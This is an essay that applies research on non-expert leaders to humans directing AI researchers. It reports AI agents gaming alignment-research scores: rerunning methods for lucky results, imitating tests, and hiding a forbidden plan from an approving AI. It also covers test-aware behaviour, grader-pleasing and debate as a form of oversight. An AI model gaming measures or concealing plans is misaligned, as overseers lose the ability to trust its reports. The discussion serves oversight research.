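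Collins acquired interactional expertise by spending years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reproduces part of an argument from 2000 between Collins and Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, an American project building detectors 4 kilometres long. Collins doubted that the team had learned enough from a 40-metre prototype. Barish replied that the prototype's background noise was already almost low enough, and that the same noise would matter 100 times less in a detector 100 times as long.

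Collins then asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which the larger machines would need to get more light into the detector. It had not. Barish agreed that adding it could introduce new noise, but he considered this a hard engineering problem, not a fundamental obstacle. Collins could not have built a detector, but he had found a gap in the director's argument. Judging how serious the gap was took more expertise, and Barish's confidence proved justified when LIGO later reached its planned sensitivity.

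Collins also passed a test in which physicists had to tell his written answers from a real physicist's. But the test excluded mathematical questions, and he took it after nearly a decade of close contact with the field. Few chief executives could spend that long on one of their departments.

Collins and Evans propose that a person could, in principle, become as fluent as a practitioner through conversation alone, though they call this a bold conjecture that may be wrong. They also suggest that fluency fades without regular contact with people who do the work, so a leader who once followed a field closely but now sees only its budgets may gradually lose that fluency. A clear explanation can also make people feel they understand a science when they do not, which is another danger for busy leaders. Collins tested this by inviting readers to work out what he should say to Barish next.

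Reading does not give a leader the specialists' knowledge either. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of notes on their book, lists several kinds of knowledge weaker than a specialist's. For example, knowing only how a bishop moves is not enough to play chess, and someone who has read a field's research papers may still not know which of them its members take seriously.

### Experience from another field

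In *They give you the keys and say 'drive it!'* (2007), Collins and Sanders discussed the expertise gap with two directors of large scientific projects. The directors had to make technical decisions about sciences in which they had never done research, and the scientists had to accept those decisions. Collins and Sanders concluded that the directors managed this through interactional expertise and referred expertise, which is expertise from one field applied to another.

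Sanders's own career is an example. He set out to be a particle physicist but managed the design and construction of an astronomical telescope for almost 17 years, according to Caltech's *Gary Sanders Retires from Managing Thirty Meter Telescope*. A paper based on two interviews, with a project manager as co-author, helps readers understand how such managers see their work, but it does not test whether they make good decisions.

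Collins and Evans write that it is unclear which kind of expertise these managers mainly use, and that it "does not seem to matter very much". But it matters a great deal when choosing a leader, because a professional manager can acquire interactional expertise on the job but has no research career in another field to draw on. Eggleton (2018) notes that managers of very large science projects have generally trained in the science, so the physics projects cannot show whether interactional expertise alone would be enough.

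*Spot the physicist*, a review of Collins and Evans's book in Physics World, argues that referred expertise is worth more than interactional expertise. The reviewer would rather have a paper on gravitational waves assessed by a physicist from another field than by a sociologist who can talk like a specialist, because the physicist has experience with mathematics, instruments and data. *On interactional expertise* objects that Collins stretches the concept too far by applying it equally to activists, journalists and some science administrators. A manager who has sat through many meetings with scientists may have learned far less than Collins did.

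Suppose a hospital chief executive who is not a doctor has to decide whether to close a heart surgery unit with a high death rate. The chief executive has contributory expertise in administration but none in surgery. A chief executive who has spent twenty years discussing cases with surgeons may know to ask whether the unit takes the sickest patients, while one who has discussed only budgets with them may not.

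A psychiatrist or former nurse in the same job could not do heart surgery either, but would have referred expertise, such as experience of reading clinical studies and dealing with patients' deaths. Researchers who record only medical degrees miss the nurse's referred expertise and everyone's interactional expertise. If the trained non-doctors who ran Chilean hospitals had plenty of interactional expertise, that might help explain why Muñoz and Otero found no sign that they did worse than trained doctors. Researchers could test managers for it by having surgeons question them and doctors from other specialties, without knowing who was who.

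### Passing hard problems upward

Economists have approached the gap by asking what bosses are for. In *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, Garicano (2000) starts from the fact that knowledge takes time to acquire, so it is wasteful for everyone to learn to solve rare problems. Workers can learn to handle common ones and pass the rest to someone who knows more.

For example, suppose ten technicians each deal with 90 common faults and 10 rare ones a month, and learning to fix the rare ones takes a year. Training one specialist instead of all ten technicians saves nine years of training, but the technicians then have to explain 100 rare faults a month to the specialist. The hierarchy is worthwhile if the explaining takes less time in total than the training it saves.

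Garicano and Hubbard, in *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, applied a later version of the model to American lawyers and estimated that working in such hierarchies raises their output by at least 30%. They had to use the model to estimate what the lawyers would have produced outside these hierarchies, so the figure depends on the model being accurate.

Senior lawyers fit the model because they usually know more law than their juniors. A hospital chief executive who is not a doctor does not fit it on medical questions. A surgeon with a difficult case asks a more specialised surgeon, who may have no authority over anyone in the hospital. The chief executive handles other kinds of problems, such as two departments competing for the same operating theatre or a dispute with an insurer, and may know more about these than any surgeon.

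Garicano's reasoning therefore allows for a professional manager at the top, provided that the hardest problems there concern management. It is less useful for problems that combine management with specialist work. Deciding whether to close the heart unit requires knowledge of both surgery and money, so no one person may know enough, and the chief executive will probably have to rely on a recommendation.

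### Approving what specialists propose

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A leader who does not know which project is best will usually approve the one a better-informed subordinate suggests, for fear of picking something worse. The subordinate then has real authority, even though the leader keeps the right to decide.

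How much this costs the leader depends on how far their interests agree. In Aghion and Tirole's model, before subtracting the cost of the leader's own effort,

leader's expected benefit = E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

Here B is the leader's benefit from the project that is best for them, and E is the chance that the leader identifies it. If the leader doesn't, there is a chance, e, that the subordinate knows the options and proposes a favourite, which the leader can expect to be worth a fraction, α, of B. The closer the leader's and subordinate's interests, the closer α is to 1.

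The table sets B at 100 and uses invented values for the rest. When the leader investigates, e falls from 0.9 to 0.6, because subordinates put less effort into proposals that the leader may overrule.

| Agreement of interests | Leader never investigates (E = 0, e = 0.9) | Leader investigates (E = 0.5, e = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Close (α = 0.8) | 72 | 74 |
| Weak (α = 0.3) | 27 | 59 |

When the leader and staff agree closely, the leader's investigation adds only 2 points, which may not be worth the effort, compared with 32 when agreement is weak. A leader who knows little can therefore do nearly as well as one who knows more, as long as the staff want the same things as the leader. This is consistent with Choudhury and colleagues' view that India's laboratories improved because the new directors shared the reformer's aims. The loss of initiative might also help explain why freedom was associated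 with innovation under NASA's less skilled section heads.

But the leader has to know how closely subordinates' interests match their own, and that may be hard to judge from outside the field. A surgeon who asks for a robot may want better results for patients or a more interesting job, and may not be sure which. Aghion and Tirole also show that subordinates whose interests differ from the leader's may withhold information that would make investigation easier, so the leader learns least when knowledge would be most useful. Giving subordinates the final say removes this reason to withhold information, but the leader gives up control.

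The calculation also assumes that the subordinate's favourite does the leader no harm on average. If one of the options is harmful, an uninformed leader can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate supplies evidence ruling it out. A chief executive who cannot tell which of three heart valves is best could still insist on a trial showing that the proposed one does not increase deaths. This works in the model because the leader can verify the evidence, but a real chief executive may need another expert to judge the trial.

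### Five grounds for trusting an expert

The leader must then decide which expert to believe. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two specialists who disagree, and listed five kinds of evidence: their arguments, whether other experts agree with them, their credentials and how other experts rate them, their interests, and their track records. A chief executive could face this choice when two heart surgeons disagree about a new operation.

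The chief executive can listen to the surgeons' arguments but cannot check most of their claims. Goldman suggests watching how the debate goes. If one surgeon answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. But Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses may seem better informed than they are. Interactional expertise would help because a listener who has it can ask about what a polished answer leaves out.

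Asking more surgeons helps only if they don't simply copy one another. Suppose each surgeon is right 80% of the time, and the chief executive thinks there is a 50% chance that the new operation is safer. If one surgeon says it is safer, the odds become 4 to 1, an 80% chance. If a second surgeon independently agrees, the odds rise to 16 to 1, a 94% chance. If the other surgeons always repeat the first one's view, the chance stays at 80%, however many of them there are.

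Surgeons who have never met may still share a teacher or a textbook, so the chief executive cannot assume that their opinions are independent. Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, agrees that going by how many experts hold a view is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions does not always hold and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. Followers might, for instance, be good at choosing whom to follow. If surgeons copy the colleague whose patients do best, a large following is a sign of that colleague's skill.

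Credentials are easy to check, but they rarely settle a dispute between two qualified surgeons. Their value also depends on whether the people who awarded them were competent. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had impressive credentials but that the scientific evidence for their expertise was very doubtful.

Outsiders can often discover an expert's interests more easily than the expert's competence. Goldman cites a study by Friedberg and colleagues of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias is not the only explanation, because the companies may have chosen more promising drugs to study, but even a reader who knows nothing about cancer has reason to ask who paid for a study. Comparing interests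 is less useful when two experts both have something to gain, and it does not reveal a bias that a whole profession shares, such as surgeons' preference for surgery.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Few people can calculate when the next solar eclipse will occur, but anyone there on the day can see whether an astronomer predicted it correctly. Similarly, a car owner who cannot explain a fault can tell whether a mechanic has fixed it. Once novices have identified a few experts this way, they can ask them about others, which also makes credentials and agreement among experts more trustworthy.

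Surgical results are harder to judge than eclipse predictions. Suppose two surgeons treat equally ill patients and have long-run death rates of 2% and 4%. After 50 operations each, there is about a 39% chance that the worse surgeon has had no more deaths than the better one. After 1,000 operations each, the chance is below 1%. In practice, the better surgeon may also take the sickest patients, and adjusting for that requires medical knowledge. Track records are even harder to use in research, where a scientist may make only a few important discoveries in a career and other people may take decades to recognise them.

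*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* questions more broadly whether novices can reach a well-justified judgement from indirect signs of reliability. Someone without the training is hardly more likely to succeed by assessing the disputed question directly. A chief executive may do better to look for a decision that does not depend on who is right, such as trying the new operation on a few suitable patients and having outsiders record the results.

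### Can money buy expertise?

John Wentworth, a researcher who writes about AI alignment, argues in *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth* that a rich organisation cannot close the expertise gap by paying for advice if it cannot recognise an expert. Someone may know how to cure cancer within five years for a billion dollars, but Jeff Bezos, then the world's richest man, could not tell that person from the thousands who wrongly claim to know, many of them sincerely. Wentworth makes the same point about a president who wants to raise national income and has plenty of economic advisers.

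Arithmetic supports the worry. Suppose 1,000 people claim to have a cure and one is right. The buyer has a test that the real expert always passes, but 5% of the others pass it too. That is more accurate than most interviews. About 50 pretenders would also pass, so anyone who passes has only about a 2% chance of being the expert.

Adding more tests can help the buyer. By the same arithmetic, if a second test is just as accurate and makes unrelated mistakes, someone who passes both has about a 29% chance of being the expert. With three such tests, the chance is about 89%. Goldman's five grounds could serve as such tests, but only if they do not all fail for the same reason. For example, a candidate who does not know how to cure anything might still argue well, attract followers and collect honours through charm.

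Another reply is that the buyer can pay for results instead of choosing a person. A buyer who offered a prize for a working cancer drug would only need to recognise a successful trial, without having to predict which scientist would produce one. Customers of pilots and mechanics can likewise soon see whether the job has been done. But somebody still has to pay for the laboratory before there is a drug to test, and those investors have to choose which scientist to back. A prize can also reward the wrong thing if the buyer describes the goal badly, for example by paying for smaller tumours when patients want to live longer.

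Buyers can also hire someone to choose the experts, but this only helps if they can recognise a good chooser. That may be easier when the results of many of the chooser's earlier choices are known. Failing that, buyers can learn enough of the field to ask better questions, although Collins's experience suggests that this could take years. Wentworth's argument is therefore strongest for work that is new and slow to show results, as much research is, and weaker for a hospital hiring a heart surgeon who may already have performed a thousand operations.

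## Can humans direct AI researchers who are better at the work?

Research on human leaders supports two opposite arguments about AI researchers. Both concern direction in the sense of choosing problems, dividing up resources and deciding which results to accept. The pessimistic argument has four premises:

1. Leaders who are experts in the core work get better results because of their expertise.
2. Expertise helps mainly by letting leaders judge the work.
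3. Humans will lack that expertise once AI researchers are much better at research than they are.
4. Nothing else can replace it.

If all four are true, humans will direct AI researchers badly, however well they manage in other ways. The optimistic argument has three premises and reaches the opposite conclusion:

1. Trained managers do well without specialist expertise.
2. The skills they contribute work with AI researchers too.
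3. Measured results keep specialists on target, even if the manager cannot judge their methods.

### Expert leaders and trained managers

A pessimist can cite the universities, economics departments and basketball teams that did better under leaders who had excelled at the work as evidence that expertise causes better results. But those findings are correlations, and in Chile's reformed hospitals, deaths fell about as much under trained managers from outside medicine as under doctors with management training. The pessimist can reply that the Chilean estimates do not rule out a moderate advantage for doctors, and that a hospital chief executive rarely has to judge an individual treatment. Deciding which experiment an AI researcher should run next is more like the job of a NASA section head, and at NASA technically skilled heads had more innovative groups.

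The Chilean result is also weaker evidence for the optimist's view than it seems. A hospital manager who knows no medicine works among hundreds of people who do, and they can object if a decision would harm patients. If AI systems took over most research, a director might have few human specialists left to ask.

An optimist can answer that the first people to direct AI researchers will mostly be researchers, who know far more about the core work than a Chilean engineer knew about surgery. That advantage may not last, because fluency in a field can fade, as Collins and Evans suggested, and later directors may never have done research themselves.

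Neither side can safely extend its evidence to a very large expertise gap. Even Goodall's least cited vice-chancellors were academics, and the Chilean managers could at least understand death rates. Organisations rarely appoint a leader who cannot follow the work at all, so nobody knows how much worse such a leader would do.

### Leading teams of AI agents

There is direct evidence that some management skills work with AI systems. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025), 249 people each led six teams of human followers and six teams of AI agents. Each leader and their three followers had to solve puzzles, such as working out why a machine had broken down. Each member held some clues that nobody else had. The leader questioned the followers, combined what they knew and gave a probability for each of five possible answers.

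People who led humans well also tended to lead AI agents well. The correlation between the two was 0.81 (plausibly 0.72 to 0.88) after adjusting for noise in the scores, and 0.67 without the adjustment. Some of this could reflect the leaders' own skill at puzzles. The adjusted correlation was still 0.69 after Weidmann and colleagues removed the part of each score that puzzle skill, fluid intelligence and typing speed could predict.

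Leaders one SD above average solved 53% of the puzzles, compared with 10% for those one SD below. After controlling for leaders' other skills, a leader one SD better raised the team's score by about 0.52 SDs with AI agents and 0.46 with humans, according to *Leadership Skills*, NBER's summary of a working paper it circulated. The better leaders of both kinds of team asked more questions, and their teams took turns in conversation more often. Leaders who expressed more positive emotion got better results from humans but not from AI agents.

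This supports the premise that managers' skills carry over, but the study also supports the pessimist's first premise. Leaders' own skill at the same kind of puzzle best predicted their total contribution, whether they led humans or AI agents, so the best leaders were partly experts.

The followers also knew things the leader did not, but the leader could understand every clue. A director of AI researchers might ask the right question, get an honest answer and still not understand it. The puzzle didn't give the agents any reason to mislead their leader, either. The experiment therefore tests whether people can draw information out of AI agents, which is only one part of directing a system that is better at the work.

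### Human specialists and AI researchers

The pessimist's second premise, that expertise helps mainly through judging work, is uncertain even for human organisations. University leaders told Goodall that credibility with staff also mattered, and nobody has measured how much each contributes. This matters because some benefits of expertise would be worth less with AI researchers.

| How a leader's expertise may help | With human specialists | With AI researchers |
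|---|---|---|
| Judging work | The leader picks better projects and notices errors | At least as useful |
| Setting standards | The leader rejects weak work and sets an example | Rejecting weak work still helps, but an example probably does not |
| Credibility | Specialists may resist someone they do not respect | Probably matters less |
| Retention | Specialists may leave a leader who does not understand them | An AI system does not resign, and the director can run more copies |

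If expertise helps mainly through judgement, a director's lack of it may be a worse problem with AI researchers. They can produce proposals by the hundred, and poor judgement does more harm when there are more to choose from, as in the example of choosing between ten proposals. The pessimist would have little to worry about if expertise had helped hospitals mainly by keeping doctors from leaving. Credibility would also still matter somewhat, since a director has to persuade human colleagues and funders.

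AI researchers are also easier for a director to test than human specialists. A hospital may wait years for one surgeon to perform 1,000 operations, but a laboratory can quickly give an AI researcher 1,000 problems with known answers. The laboratory can also reword a question, or change one detail to see whether the answer changes. TheoPhysEval, for example, is a set of 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, written by physicists, that would each take a world expert about a day or less. The best AI agent got 98% of the answers right, at a cost of less than $3 per problem, according to the physicists' abstract, quoted by Tabarrok (2026) in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*.

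A director who knew no physics could learn from this that the agent is good at such problems. But somebody had to know the answers, so the result is only indirect evidence about problems nobody has solved. An AI system may also behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI researcher that makes a mistake a human would be unlikely to make, naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the test's purpose to the system it is testing.

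A director can assume less about an AI researcher's goals than about a human specialist's. A surgeon has spent years among people who care about patients, can lose the right to practise and usually wants the operation to succeed. Hospital managers can rely on this without arranging it. India's laboratories improved under directors who shared the reformer's goals, and in Aghion and Tirole's model, leaving the real decisions to subordinates does little harm if their interests match the leader's. Whether an AI researcher's interests match the director's is a question for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. A director who trusts the system's alignment research on the assumption that their interests match is assuming what that research is supposed to establish.

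A highly capable AI researcher may still be hard to direct. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an OpenAI model that solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted, and is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is a commentator's impression, not a measurement. An optimist could point out that developers can train an AI system's behaviour far more directly than a hospital can train a surgeon's, but to do so they need some way to tell good behaviour from behaviour that only looks good.

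### Are AI researchers already better?

The premise that humans will lack the necessary expertise is already partly true. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI systems with human experts at designing experiments and interpreting the results. It used eight AI research tasks in areas such as selecting training data and adjusting trained models. Each task had a score to improve and a limit of 40 hours on one powerful processor. The person or AI system in charge decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The same second AI system always wrote the code and ran the experiments, with no indication of whether its instructions came from a human.

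Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and compared the AI systems with the best expert attempt at each task. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, meaning it typically reached a given score with less than half the computing time. The true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Opus 5.5 refused one task, but its advantage was almost the same on the other seven.

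These experts were directing an AI system rather than doing the laboratory work themselves, and another AI system directed it more efficiently. Human experts may therefore already be weaker candidates than AI systems for a post like that of the NASA section head, who helps to choose the next experiment. The efficiency of the best AI systems relative to the experts has also doubled about every three months since December 2025.

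However, the tasks came with a clear score, which real research often lacks. Jaffe and Sherburn also ran four of the tasks without telling the AI systems how the score was calculated. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant. The comparison was also unfair to the AI, because the experts knew the scoring rule.

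The experts were still better at deciding whether a result was real. The most successful ones began by measuring how much scores varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment. The study did not test whether people or AI systems are better at choosing problems worth solving.

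None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn checked contained a component that was new to the research literature. None of the human experts' submissions did either, so producing new components is not clearly a human strength.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested AI agents on alignment research by having them try to reduce ten known faults in small AI models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). Five agents worked on each fault at the same time. They read the research literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes and saw the scores, then repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

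Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety each took up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human proposal for all seven, in an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' winning method was also the best of about 150 scored methods, and the highest of 150 scores is usually partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison of ability.

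In another test, which bears more directly on whether human direction helps, they started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Both sets reached similar results. The agents could abandon the human idea after giving it a fair try, which limited the harm from poor suggestions. Good suggestions did not clearly help.

Humans still directed much of this experiment, deciding which faults mattered, how to measure them and what the agents were not allowed to do. The choice of measures mattered because methods that agents developed using only one test of a fault did not generalise well. This division of labour resembles the one Griffiths and colleagues recommended for hospitals, in which people at the top set goals and leave methods to the specialists. But choosing a good set of tests for deception takes expertise in alignment, so the humans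 in charge were relying on specialist knowledge.

### Judging research proposals

Humans still seem better than AI systems at judging proposals for AI safety research. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten researchers scored proposals written by an AI system, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then selected 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher had strongly and confidently preferred one to the other. They estimated that another experienced researcher would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. The best AI system they tested did so 60% of the time, and most of the others did no better than chance.

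The 77% measures agreement, which is not the same as accuracy. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better. If two researchers make independent mistakes and each has a chance q of preferring the better proposal, then:

chance that they agree = q² + (1 − q)²

An agreement rate of 77% would mean that each researcher was right about 87% of the time. But researchers who share a fashionable mistake can agree and still be wrong. An AI system that recognized the mistake would be marked down for disagreeing with them.

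Researchers also agreed much less before the selection. Their initial preferences across all the proposals matched 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. By the same formula, each researcher would have been right about 62% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for judgements that researchers were confident about after discussion, and to 77% when Baig and colleagues kept only the pairs with a large difference in scores and limited how often any one proposal appeared.

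The estimate of 77% is rough. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues compared one person's score for the first with another person's score for the second. Agreement was 83% where a single researcher had scored both, but only 50 of the 92 pairs met that condition. A reader commenting on *TASTE* on the online forum LessWrong calculated that researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion. Both the humans and the AI systems might do better with more time.

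Other tests of judgement have a similar limitation. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,099 proposals drawn from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, and treats the reviewers' ratings of soundness as the correct answers. Such tests can show whether an AI system could stand in for a human reviewer, but they are less useful for showing which is right when the AI and the reviewer disagree.

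AI systems lead in some kinds of research, but not yet in all kinds of work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six leading models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The premise that humans will lack the relevant expertise is therefore best supported for choosing experiments that improve a known score. It is less well supported for choosing problems and deciding what counts as success, though the pessimist can fairly reply that the systems are improving quickly.

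### Can debate help a less expert judge?

The last premise of the pessimistic argument is that nothing can replace expertise. One proposed replacement is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less knowledgeable judge chooses between them. Proponents hope that each system will expose the other's mistakes, so that the judge only has to follow the dispute. Goldman similarly advises novices to watch how two experts answer each other's objections.

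Early results on debate depended on what information the judge had. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) recounts a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues in which debate helped when the AI debaters had read a text that the judge had not. Kenton and colleagues found weak effects or none that year when the judge had the same information as the debaters but was less capable. A director who has all the data but cannot interpret it is closer to the judge in the second study.

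Later experiments have tested people with mistaken beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Reading a debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while talking to a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time, lowered it by 1.3%. After debates, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the people.

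The newest of these experiments, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), recruited 507 people online to judge claims about ten scientific and technological developments little known to the public. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. The debates were short, with each AI system making three statements of up to 100 words. The table shows how often people or groups chose the correct claim of two.

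| Help received | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| A single AI adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong claim | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, followed by a group vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| A debate, followed by a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements after debates were statistically significant, but the final accuracy was not high, given that someone who guessed would be right half the time. Going by the percentages, 53 of the 92 people who judged a debate on their own were right afterwards, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 68%. Debate did more to correct false beliefs than to give people a specialist's judgement.

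Voting improved accuracy, and discussion did not improve it further. Confidence was also a useful guide to accuracy. Among judges who had read a debate, those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judges were that confident. A director could act on confident judgements and ask for more evidence about the rest.

Even a group that is right 65% of the time arguably should not be running a laboratory. But these were members of the public who had read about 600 words, whereas a professional director would have months to learn the field and could demand evidence instead of relying on arguments. The experiments don't show how well debate would work when the subject is beyond the best human specialists, because the researchers who wrote the questions knew the answers.

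Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps by having weaker AI systems judge stronger ones' answers to programming and logic problems. One system proposed an answer and another could criticise it. In three of five pairings of systems, the criticism helped the judge tell right answers from wrong ones. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking once it had the critic's opinion. A single criticism worked about as well as a longer exchange.

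With only five pairings, the explanation is tentative, but it suggests that a human director should ask critics to describe errors in a form the director can check. For example, someone who could not have written a program can still run it on an input that a critic says will make it fail. When a critic can reduce an error to a fact the director can confirm, the critic's expertise partly replaces the director's own.

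### Managing by results

Hospital managers rarely need to settle such disputes, because they can look at what happens to patients. The optimist's last premise is that people can manage AI researchers by results too. This worked well in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. Once people had chosen the tests, the agents improved their scores on all ten faults without human advice on methods. The improvements also appeared on a further test the agents had never seen, and in larger AI models.

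A less capable AI system has also trained a more capable one with the help of measured results. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had received only part of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after full alignment training.

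One objection is that specialists may improve the measure without improving what it stands for, and some of the agents tried to do this. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent reran an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Other agents designed training data to imitate the test, or hid a forbidden plan from the AI system that approved their proposals. None of the cheating produced a winning method.

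The scores did not reveal the cheating. Chen and colleagues caught it by having an AI system read the agents' work, including their reasoning. This can be seen as a success for safeguards, much as audits keep hospitals from falsifying their records, but somebody first had to know what cheating would look like. The 2.4% also includes only the cases confirmed by Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, which might miss kinds of cheating that it would not recognise in its own work.

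### Research without a death rate

A hospital's death rate is an imperfect measure, but almost everyone agrees that fewer avoidable deaths are better. The hospital can count deaths within weeks, and if they rise, the board can replace the chief executive before most future patients arrive. A manager who knows no medicine can therefore notice a mistake without being able to explain it.

Much alignment research has no agreed measure of success. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute consider research meant to show whether a new and more capable AI system is safe to use. Developers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and signals from inside the system, because they can't give the system a chance to cause serious harm and measure how often it does. They then have to judge what these substitutes imply about the system's behaviour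 in situations nobody has tried.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that people are bad at such judgements and that AI researchers could make the errors harder to find, even without intending to deceive. One reason is that developers train AI systems to produce work that people approve of. Suppose an AI researcher is prone to 100 kinds of mistake and human reviewers can recognise 80. If training removes those 80, the reviewers will find nothing wrong with its work, although it still makes the other 20. In a hospital, the death rate would eventually reveal the mistakes that reviewers missed.

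The amount of evidence can also be misleading. Suppose a safe AI system always passes all ten studies, an unsafe one has a 50% chance of passing each, and the two are equally likely beforehand. If the studies are independent, an unsafe system has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing them all, so a system that passes has less than a 0.1% chance of being unsafe. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten studies share a mistaken assumption that lets any system pass. An unsafe system would then pass them all about 10% of the time, and a system that passes would have about a 9% chance of being unsafe.

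Copies of one AI researcher are likely to share assumptions because they have the same training, so ten favourable papers from them may give a director little more evidence than one. A director can notice this without being able to do the research, but needs some idea of which assumptions the papers depend on.

One reply is that science has always involved people judging work they only partly understand. Bowkis and colleagues themselves compare the humans in a highly automated research programme to a body that awards research grants. Such bodies have backed many mistaken ideas, and science has progressed anyway. Physicists widely believed in the aether, a substance that supposedly carried light, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led them to abandon it. Believing in the aether did not prevent anyone from correcting the mistake later, but if developers wrongly conclude that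 a powerful AI system is safe, they may be unable to correct theirs.

That answer applies most strongly to systems capable of causing a catastrophe. Mistakes about weaker systems can serve as warnings, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch. They worry that methods that work on weaker systems may fail on stronger ones. They give reasons for this worry but don't measure how often reviewers miss errors in AI researchers' work compared with humans' work.

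Appointing a more eminent human might not solve the problem. When experienced safety researchers first scored the proposals in *TASTE*, they agreed only slightly more often than chance, so it is unclear whose judgement a board should look for. Hospitals can compare how patients fared under different chief executives, but without a comparable record for people who direct AI researchers, it is a matter of opinion which of them has relevant expertise.

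### How to test human directors

No study has yet put directors with different amounts of expertise in charge of identical teams of AI researchers. Such a test would be easier to run than any comparison of hospital chief executives. Every director could have a copy of the same AI team, and if directors were also assigned to problems at random, selection effects would largely disappear.

Jaffe and Sherburn's set-up keeps the AI coder the same while the director changes. Researchers could extend it by comparing specialists with scientists from other fields and with experienced managers who have never done research. Including the managers would add the comparison with outsiders that most studies of human leaders lack. Researchers could also have each group work with and without an AI critic to test whether criticism narrows the gap between the groups.

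The directors would need problems whose answers the experimenters know and the AI researchers do not. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research completed after the AI system's training data ends, or questions that only a specialist can judge reliably. To imitate alignment research, the experimenters could hide the score until the directors had decided which results to accept. The experimenters could then count how often each group of directors accepted a wrong result, and repeat the test with more capable AI researchers to see whether the number rises as the expertise gap grows.
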